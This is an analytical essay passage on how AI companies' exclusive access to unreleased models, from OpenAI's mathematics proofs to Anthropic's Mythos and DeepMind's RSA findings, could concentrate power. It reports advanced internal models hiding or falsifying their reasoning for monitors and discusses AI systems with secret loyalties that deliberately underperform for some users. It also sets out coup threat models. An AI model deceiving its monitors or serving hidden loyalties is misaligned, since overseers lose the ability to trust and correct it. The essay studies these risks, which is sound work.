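Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is an outside force. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

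On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, so its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite. The official problem statement accepts an example with an outside force.

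After hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI started work on the problems on 1 September, using an unreleased model that it had been training since 28 August. It set up groups of AI agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. OpenAI then gave this result to other agents and moved them to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

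The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. On 15 August, with help from several companies' models, they had found a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, and hoped to use it on the Navier–Stokes equations next.

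Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing about the pair's progress, but they disagree about how much else reached the company. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone. But he had put all the drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that approach.

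OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before the pair published it. It said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI gave different groups of agents every official version of the problem, including the two that allow an outside force, and the agents may have been able to read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The agents could therefore have found this route without a leak, but outsiders would need OpenAI's records to check whether they did.

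Even if OpenAI learned nothing beyond the rumour, the case shows how easily a small team can lose its lead. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their Euler result to themselves for about two weeks when OpenAI, which had enough computing power to try every Millennium problem at once, heard the rumour. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science".

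OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes proof to itself for only three days, then chose to share it. It said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress and did not intend to claim the prize. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) puts the computing cost at $15 million, a figure that comes from the other side of the dispute. If it is right, the prize would not have covered the cost.

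Publicity may have been worth much more. Information Age points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. If impressive mathematics raised that by 0.1 per cent, the gain would be $1.4 billion, more than 90 times the alleged cost. Nobody has shown that it did, but the comparison explains why a company might prefer to publish a theorem rather than keep it secret, since a secret proof about idealised fluids earns nothing and gives its owner no power over anyone.

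OpenAI didn't stay ahead on this problem for long, either. Tao reported on his blog that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force.

### Hundreds of unpublished solutions

OpenAI had been publishing mathematics from unreleased models since at least May, when it shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In August, Hammersley (2026) argued in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that access to such models gave researchers inside AI companies a significant advantage over everyone else. Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so they had this advantage too.

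In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that solutions to open problems were being held back. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced in a post of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not publish the solutions. It said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was discussing how best to inform the field.

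Anyone working on an open problem now had reason to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it. A doctoral student might have been three years into a thesis on one of the hundred problems. OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty by publishing a list of the problems, even without the proofs, but the list would also have encouraged rivals to try them.

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead created an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which can advise the company but cannot make it do anything. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer, another member, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

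AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations of 29 September, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If companies do it anyway, AGMAI wants them to release significant results as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding them. It also asks them to publish, with each result, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve.

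A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released its results, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count in *On mass-produced math* as 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly one in eleven. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

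The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the whole exercise would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A rival could easily afford that but would lack an equally good model.

The most celebrated paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The positions of the function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrow part of the region where zeros might lie. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

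Leech and colleagues nevertheless rate the practical value of this result as "none". The result removes chance from some algorithms, such as tests of whether a number is prime, but the versions that use chance are already fast. If OpenAI had kept the proof secret for ten years, it would have gained almost nothing except the credit it could have claimed at the end.

OpenAI followed only part of AGMAI's advice. It disclosed the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used, and it promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to fund workshops and conferences. But it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. AGMAI had also asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own GitHub page while it looked for alternatives.

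OpenAI did not accept the request to stop testing. It argued that it has to evaluate unreleased models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields, and said it was working to release the model responsibly. The argument has some merit, because a test made of solved problems may only show that a model remembers the solutions. Open problems avoid this, but each one the model solves gives the company another result that nobody else has, even if the company never meant to collect such results.

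Another group of mathematicians, the Association for Human Mathematics, rejected the release altogether. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the group complained that nobody had asked for this work, called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

OpenAI did have a kind of power here, because it decided when and in what form an entire field would learn the answers to hundreds of its questions. According to the Information Age article, some of the papers were so badly written that a senior mathematician said he would, as a journal editor, have thrown one "straight into the bin". OpenAI had power over a profession's work and prestige, but it could not use that power to command anyone outside mathematics, and it had much less of it once the papers were public.

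### Yang–Mills and the chosen reviewers

By 27 October, OpenAI had announced three more results from an internal model. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column, lists a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in mathematics, a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in computer science, and a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Yang–Mills theory is the basis of modern particle physics, but nobody had shown that its quantum version makes complete mathematical sense.

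OpenAI gave each result to a team of outside experts, whom it called shepherds. They were to understand and check the proof, write an explanation, make sure it credited earlier work, and decide how to make the material public. For a while, only OpenAI and a few people it had chosen had the full results.

AGMAI objected. On 27 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted its call for immediate release. AGMAI wanted understanding to develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". It added that OpenAI had attributed the delay to finishing the Lean version, which by OpenAI's own account was now complete. The quoted words do not name a result, but they refer to "the scientists asked by OpenAI to lead this work". That description fits the shepherds, and the October papers had already been public for three weeks, so the call almost certainly concerned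 the new results, though it is less clear whether it covered all three.

The Yang–Mills team had five physicists and mathematicians and was chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended theorem.

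In this check, the committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work. In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues argued from this experience that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. The same day, they released everything they still held and marked it as unassessed.

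The committee's checks were useful, but the committee could have done them without secrecy. Other physicists could have noticed the weak theorem, perhaps sooner, if they had been able to see it. The best argument for the delay is that it kept people from relying on a claim nobody had assessed, but a clear warning on the files would have done much the same.

The table shows how long OpenAI, or OpenAI and its chosen reviewers, had each set of results before the public did. The first date is the earliest on record, so most of the gaps are minimums.

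| Result | In hand by | Public on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup | 5 September | 8 September | 3 days |
| Zeta function paper | 30 September (date on the paper) | 6 October | 6 days |
| More than 100 open problems | 21 September | 6 October, if all were in that release | 15 days |
| Last of the Yang–Mills material | 27 October | 25 November | 29 days |

A month is short compared with the six years that GCHQ was alone in knowing about public-key cryptography, but it counts for more in a field where a model can settle a famous problem in 88 hours. OpenAI also kept the model that found the proof, which is more valuable than the proof itself. It still had not released the model on 6 October, so it could keep producing results that outsiders could read but had no means to match.

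The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis need not make any real program faster, although it may look more useful than the other results. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a large set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. It implies that the worst-case time a computer needs for n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. A disproof means that the time can grow more slowly. Many practical tasks reduce to problems of this kind, so a faster method could be valuable, but the disproof concerns what happens as n becomes very large.

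### Claude Mythos and flaws in software

Knowing about software flaws can give a company power much more directly than knowing theorems can. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws and write programs to exploit them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could also carry out multi-stage attacks.

Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. At first only Anthropic's staff and a small set of customers could use it. The company then gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a coalition of organisations that maintain important software and infrastructure, so that they could find and repair flaws in their systems. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Everyone else, including many companies, hospitals and governments, had to wait.

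The case for the restriction is that without it, attackers would have got the tool on the same day as defenders. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, repair it and get users to install the repair. Outsiders also benefit to some extent, because when Apple fixes a flaw in its software, the repair reaches users outside Glasswing.

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly the partners work. Suppose, with invented rates, that they repair a fraction r of the remaining flaws each month. After t months the share left is

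(1 − r)ᵗ

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities has a midpoint of six and a half months. If rivals catch up in that time, fixing 10% of the remaining flaws each month would leave about half of them in place, and fixing 30% would leave about a tenth. Anthropic warned that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. On these estimates, Glasswing could reduce the damage but not fix all the flaws before others had similar tools.

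The main objection is that Anthropic, a private company, decided which infrastructure was important enough to protect and which organisations it could trust, without agreed rules or democratic control. A country that needs an American company's permission to find security flaws in its own power grid does not fully control its defence. Control over access also gives governments, criminals and political factions a reason to put pressure on the company or place their own people inside it. These objections would apply even if Anthropic had chosen its partners perfectly.

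Anthropic learned early what its model Mythos could do and formed closer relations with some of the world's most important companies. It also gained influence, since organisations that want protection have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever provides it. The company could presumably have used Mythos to collect flaws for itself or to sell to an intelligence service, but there is no public sign that it did either.

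The end of this exclusivity is harder to date than the publication of a proof, because Anthropic widened access in stages and each flaw stopped being useful once the software's maker repaired it. Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026 would put the best open-weight models of that month roughly level with the best closed models of March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. The comparison is loose, partly because such estimates can leave out restricted models. It suggests that a company may have a dangerous cyber capability to itself for about half a year, or less if another leading company catches up first.

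That is long enough to do great harm. A small group with a collection of unrepaired flaws could disrupt hospitals, banks or communications when it chose, and would need fewer skilled people than before. This capability still falls well short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because the victims would keep their armies and could disconnect and rebuild their systems. Mythos nevertheless came closer to usable power than any of the mathematical results did. Anthropic's own choices had the most influence on how that power was used.

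### Weaknesses in old RSA keys

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA encryption with 1,024-bit keys. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Digital signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message or a piece of software. The research took only weeks, according to Digg's report.

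Factoring an RSA key means splitting its published number n, which has about 309 digits in a 1,024-bit key, into its two primes. Attacking many keys together can be cheaper than attacking them one at a time if part of the work is the same for all of them. If the shared work costs S and each key then costs a further c, the average cost for N keys is

S/N + c

If S were $1 million and c were $1,000, one key would cost $1,001,000, but a thousand keys would cost $2,000 each. This kind of attack would suit an intelligence service with a large archive of intercepted messages much better than a criminal who wants to read one person's email.

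Google DeepMind had these findings to itself for weeks or perhaps a few months before announcing them. By publishing, it gained scientific credit and gave anyone still using the old keys another reason to replace them. It lost little, because most current systems use longer keys and it presumably has no intercepted messages to read. An intelligence service might have kept the findings secret, since some of its targets probably still use old equipment.

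The decision would have been much harder if the weaknesses had affected the 2,048-bit keys that are now common. Organisations would need years to replace those, and a detailed announcement would have helped attackers in the meantime. Silence would have left Google DeepMind, and anyone it told, able to attack a large part of the world's communications. None of the companies has yet publicly faced that choice.

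## Does studying a model without deploying it reduce the danger or move it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got their results in 2026 by running their models, sometimes thousands of copies at a time. A study-only strategy would rule this out, so the model would have far fewer chances to do harm by itself. But its owner would still be the only one with the findings.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

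*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. The paper, published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of these people can refuse.

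AI systems that outperform the best human experts could weaken this check in three ways. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a government while working for somebody else. A chief executive might order one generation of AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next, and eventually into military systems. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers.

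An AI system's loyalties, open or secret, are most dangerous once governments and armies use it, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they never do. If everyone had the same capabilities, rival groups could keep each other in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow to fewer projects and to fewer people within each.

Fewer projects may be able to compete, because the largest training run could cost over a billion dollars by early 2027. By April 2025, only three companies had topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. A company whose AI does its research could also get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge several projects into one for security.

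Inside each project, managers may bar most employees from using the most dangerous capabilities while the chief executive or a head of state demands unrestricted access. AI systems could also replace the researchers who need access today. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superhuman AI systems, and outsiders might not know how capable those systems were.

This argument relies on scenarios and has little direct historical evidence. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without AI, and Forethought is concerned with AI capabilities far beyond those of 2025.

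### What changes when the model does no work

Forethought's argument is about AI systems that people put to work, and this section extends it to a model that people only study. Such a model can't replace a soldier or an official, and it can't act on a secret loyalty even if it has one, so both of those dangers are much weaker. Exclusive access remains, but it is worth less to the owner, who has findings that people have read and understood instead of millions of AI workers.

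The table applies the same reasoning to two less strict arrangements.

| Arrangement | AI workforce loyal to the owner | Secret loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | None from this model | The model has no way to act on them | To what people have managed to read |
| A model that only answers questions | None, unless people follow its plans step by step | The model could slant its answers | To an answer to any question the owner thinks of |
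| Internal deployment | Yes, inside the organisation | The model could act on them and pass them to later models | To the answers and to the model's labour |

Some capabilities on Forethought's list would be easier than others to obtain through microscope AI. A document can contain a weapon design or describe a software flaw, but persuading millions of people takes continuing work.

Forethought also describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three need AI that serves the plotters: robots with a badly designed chain of command, robots with a secret loyalty, and a private army that AI designs and builds in secret. The fourth is to hack the robots of the country's own army. A group that had learned of a suitable flaw by studying a model could try this without deploying the model, if the army had robots and the group had skilled hackers.

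Loyalties could also return through other models. People mostly learn about AI itself from interpretability research, and they might learn how to hide a loyalty so well that no auditor can find it. Whoever owns that finding could build a hidden loyalty into an ordinary product and sell that product to a government. Forethought similarly warns that exclusive access helps people obtain both open and secret loyalties.

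### Why it might reduce the danger

Anyone who wants to misuse a studied model needs people at every step. Researchers have to find the knowledge, work out what it means and write it down, and then other people have to act on it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that leaders who try to grab power today need help from many others, which forces them to offer justifications that supporters will accept. AI could remove this constraint by replacing the supporters, but a model that is only studied doesn't replace them.

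Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person who reads the model has a 2% chance of refusing to take part in a misuse and telling someone outside. If n readers decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 98% for 200 readers and 64% for 50. Even a leak would help in one way, by ending the owner's exclusive possession.

People who study a model also have to understand what they find. An engineer who supervises thousands of AI agents may have little idea of what most of them are doing, but a researcher has to understand at least part of a finding to explain it to a manager. The work is also slow, which leaves time for doubts and arguments.

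A company can weaken this check by dividing up the work. A researcher can explain how one protein binds to another without knowing what a colleague plans to do with the answer. People with doubts may also stay silent because they think they are alone. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win a coup, so a minority can succeed even when most soldiers privately disapprove. Researchers in separate, secret teams could easily fail to realize that their colleagues share their doubts. The 98% is therefore too high for a company that chooses its readers for loyalty and keeps them apart.

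Still, studying a model without deploying it has a real advantage over internal deployment, because an owner who only studies a model has to persuade people to help, while one who runs it can give it tasks directly.

### Why it might only move the danger

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has spent several years on a design for powerful AI without goals of its own, but he does not think it would prevent people from misusing the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the design "Scientist AI". It would develop theories that explain data and use them to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Because people would ask it questions, it is closer to an oracle than to a microscope, but like a microscope, it is meant to let people gain knowledge from AI without letting the AI act.

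Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training would work. The developers first label their data so that the system treats most texts as claims somebody made, and not as facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it, and a false belief explains this better than a flat Earth. The system then learns to estimate

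Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

where P is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to statement y in context x after seeing the data D. Training never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, so it has no direct reason to favour answers that steer people.

The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which should be rare. But the paper gives only requirements for labeling the data, not a finished method, so the result applies to a system that nobody has built at full scale.

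A safety check decides whether to release each answer. Let h₁ be the predicted probability of harm if the system answers and h₀ the probability if it stays silent. The check withholds the answer when

log[h₁/(1 − h₁)] − log[h₀/(1 − h₀)] > α

If answering raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). The check would block the answer if the threshold α were 2 but allow it if α were 3. Whoever runs the system can choose α or remove the check, so the check offers little protection against the owner.

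Bengio and his co-authors exclude deliberate misuse by people from the guarantees in their 2026 paper. Their 2025 paper warns that a bad actor could ask Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon. It also warns that a bad actor could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. People could carry out each step themselves, like the operator of Bostrom's oracle.

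In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that a small group using AI to build a lasting dictatorship was probably even more likely than humans losing control of AI. He thought so partly because he now saw a way to avoid an accidental loss of control. His ranking therefore depends on Scientist AI working, and someone who doubts that it will could still consider loss of control the bigger danger.

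Bengio runs a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. He gave it a prominent board partly to stop the technology from becoming "a tool of domination" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He evidently expects whoever has the system to need supervision, even if the system does not.

Microscope AI has the same weakness as Scientist AI, though to a lesser extent. Its owner can't ask it for a weapon design and may search for years without finding one. But once the owner has found a design, the model's lack of goals doesn't stop them from using it.

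### Why it might make things worse

When a company releases a model, other people can use its abilities and discover its faults. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), public scrutiny often leads companies to improve a released model once problems become visible, but the public can't react to problems it never sees in a model used only internally. The paper adds that regulations require little disclosure before a model is released.

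A study-only strategy could leave the public knowing even less. Outsiders sometimes learn about the models a company uses internally when those models misbehave. *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that does no work is much less likely to cause such an incident, which is good in itself but removes one way for outsiders to learn what a company has.

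The public also loses the chance to defend itself with the model. Hospitals outside Project Glasswing lost that chance while Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos. Davidson sees the same problem in politics, where leaders could gain a big strategic advantage by controlling powerful AI and denying it to their opponents.

This argument is convincing for knowledge that helps defenders at least as much as attackers. It fails for something like a simple recipe for a deadly virus, which a single reader could misuse and most people could do little to guard against. Publishing that recipe would be more dangerous than trusting one company with it, though that would be risky too.

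Whether a study-only strategy reduces the danger therefore depends on the alternative. It looks safer than internal deployment by the same company, which would involve the same secrecy plus an AI workforce. It concentrates power more than public release does. The claim that it merely moves the danger makes most sense when the alternative is a superhuman agent with its own goals. Even then, the move could be an improvement, because people need allies and sleep and eventually die, while the agent may be impossible to stop.

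### If a few people can do all the reading

Much of the protection described so far comes from needing many people to interpret a model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls human expertise a bottleneck because researchers have to form hypotheses, design experiments and revise their ideas. In some automated systems, people still choose the experiments and a language model does the analysis. Newer AI agents design the experiments themselves and use the results to decide what to try next.

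These agents can't yet replace a large team. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading activations give the agents no clear gains. An agent can also learn about a model from its behaviour alone, but it is then questioning the model rather than examining its internals.

Checking the agents' work is also difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the agents' explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but closer examination revealed problems with using this agreement as a test. For knowledge that no human has, there would be no expert explanation to compare with.

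Better agents would seriously weaken the case that study-only reduces the danger. If they cut the number of readers from 200 to 5, the chance that someone objects in the earlier example would fall from 98% to about 10%. It could be even lower, because the remaining five would probably be senior people whom the owner trusts.

The reading agents would also be a small AI workforce, and some might be secretly loyal to one person. An agent loyal to the chief executive could report a valuable finding to the chief executive and leave it out of everyone else's results. Forethought describes a more general version, in which an AI system helps one person fully and deliberately does worse for others. The model under study would still take no actions, but such agents would bring back the dangers that studying it without deploying it was supposed to remove.

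If studying a model without deploying it only moves the danger to whoever holds the knowledge, automating that study is more troubling, because the holder could be a handful of people. Automation's effect on public oversight is less clear. It could let an independent auditor with a small staff examine a very large model, but the auditor would still need the owner's permission.

A company could require many people to read each finding even when software had made most of those readers unnecessary. But the extra readers would cost money and slow the work, and managers could drop the rule whenever they were in a hurry.

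### The temptation to use the model

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems which only inform people will lose out to agents that act. One reason is that waiting for a person slows a system down. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, then by Amdahl's law, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. People can also introduce errors. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided chess contests between human-computer teams.

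Using a model as a microscope takes even more human time than using it as a tool that gives answers. If people account for 95% of the time needed to obtain and use a finding, an agent that did their part instantly would complete the process 20 times as fast.

Gwern's other reason is that acting helps an AI system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should be at least as good as a tool, because it can always choose only to report its conclusions, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

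Someone who only wants to read a model's knowledge may not need a model that is good at acting, because large models get much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of data. That could be true of patterns already in the data, such as the link between Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments, but it is much less plausible for discoveries that require extended work. Nothing suggests, for example, that a researcher could have read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the model's weights before the agents started working on it.

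Current training methods strengthen Gwern's argument. Mills says reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, is one of the techniques behind AI's rapid improvement. Hubinger's version of microscope AI trains a model only to predict, so developers who followed it would have to give up reinforcement learning and probably some of the capability it adds.

Gwern calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". It is especially unstable for the owner of a microscope, who could easily start using the model as an agent. The owner already has the trained model and the computers to run it, and might need only days to connect it to other software. *Tools want to become agents* suggests that even a tool might recommend this change. If its owner asks for the best plan to achieve some goal, the plan should use the owner's most effective resources, and the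 AI may be the most effective one. A company whose rival is catching up could reach the same conclusion without asking a model.

Bengio's own work has moved towards agents. He told Wiblin that the world is demanding and building them, and that LawZero plans to develop an agent from Scientist AI after building a safety check for other companies' agents. He believes such an agent would keep the same kind of safety guarantees. Even if it does, its owner would have an AI workforce, which they would not have under a study-only strategy.

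Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. An owner with a long lead or no need for revenue could resist that pressure for longer, and a government that wanted one particular finding might have little reason to give in. Still, the argument is strong enough that most companies' promises to study a model and never use it deserve little trust unless something besides their own restraint enforces them. Without such enforcement, a company could suddenly remove the check that human readers provide, and outsiders would not notice because the project is secret.

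### Keeping a model inside the company

AI companies are now debating whether to keep their best models from the public, but they are mostly discussing deploying the models internally rather than only studying them. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some people favour reserving future frontier models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

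Their worry is partly that the models are hard to control even in internal tests. Sources told Mills that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risk that it deceives its developers.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, the spokesperson said. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees still feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

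In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain why internal deployment could be more dangerous than public release. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers. Staff may use versions that never refuse a request, and a model that helps with research might have permission to change the code used to train its successors. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about what companies actually do, and much of their account therefore describes what could happen.

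The main dangers it considers are that a model with hidden goals gains resources while automating AI research, and that a company gains great power without anyone noticing. Microscope AI would largely prevent the first, because the model does no research. It would make the second slower and harder, but not impossible.

Stix and colleagues also distinguish three groups who might have access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a few leaders, perhaps only the chief executive. A chief executive acting alone could give orders to a working model immediately, but one who only had tools for studying the model would have an enormous amount of material to read.

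Companies have strong reasons to deploy models internally. Doing so lets them automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most valuable employees, and keeps competitors from using the result. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests it will keep every earlier model to itself.

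Their definition of internal deployment covers making a system available for "access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, "access" could include only examining a model's activations. A law based on this wording might therefore cover microscope AI, while one that mentioned only "use" might leave it out, even though the owner could still learn something dangerous.

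Some people described to Mills a solution in which the leading companies keep the most advanced models in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. The public would get some of the benefits, but the companies would see every discovery first and would also have the models working for them. By Forethought's reasoning, this would be more dangerous than microscope AI in all three respects.

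## Which ways of sharing the knowledge have been proposed?

A company that keeps its most capable model in-house could still publish what it learns, let outsiders question or examine the model, give them a vote on how the project runs, or pay them part of the profits. All four ideas have supporters, but each would leave the company with something nobody else has.

| What outsiders get | What the owner may still have alone |
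|---|---|
| The findings | The model, which may produce the next finding |
| Use of the model | The weights, and the power to withdraw access |
| A vote in the project | Control of whatever the vote does not cover |
| Money | All of the knowledge |

Few of these proposals concern insights extracted from a model. One that does is from the mathematicians in AGMAI, who wanted OpenAI to publish results that came from its model's answers. Most of the others concern access to AI systems or research into building them. These need some adjustment to apply to extracted insights, because a company can't withdraw a finding from a rival that has already learned it, as it can withdraw a customer's access to a model.

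The proposals can be compared by asking whether they end exclusive possession or only compensate people for it, who decides what is too dangerous to share, why the leader would agree, and whether a joint project would become an even larger monopoly than the companies it replaced.

### Publishing the findings

The most direct remedy is a duty to publish findings by a deadline. In 1996, the leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project agreed to release new DNA sequences within about a day. Celera, a private competitor, combined the public data with its own, which it did not release on the same terms. The agreement stopped the public project from hoarding the genome, but it also helped a rival that had made no such promise. A publication duty for AI companies would likewise help foreign rivals if it applied in only one country.

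A later deadline leaves time for checks or repairs. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. To see how a deadline would affect a lead, suppose again that rivals rediscover a secret at a rate r of 5% a month, so that it lasts 20 months on average. If the owner must publish after D months, the average becomes

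(1 − e^(−rD))/r

A deadline for sharing helps least with the insights that are quickest to use. A three-month deadline leaves a head start of 2.8 months. That would be trivial for a drug target, which needs years of trials, but it may be long enough for someone with a new way to break codes to read a whole archive of messages.

OpenAI gave up almost nothing by publishing theorems, but a government that published a way to read a rival's messages would soon lose access to them. So voluntary publication will probably leave out the findings that give their owner the most power over other people. A law could require those to be published too, though a government that hoped to use them might exempt itself. AGMAI's call for prompt release is still only a request, and OpenAI has partly followed it.

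### Spreading power and spreading hazards

Publishing everything would end exclusive possession, but it would also give everyone the dangerous findings. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines this trade-off for the code, algorithms and scientific ideas from AI research.

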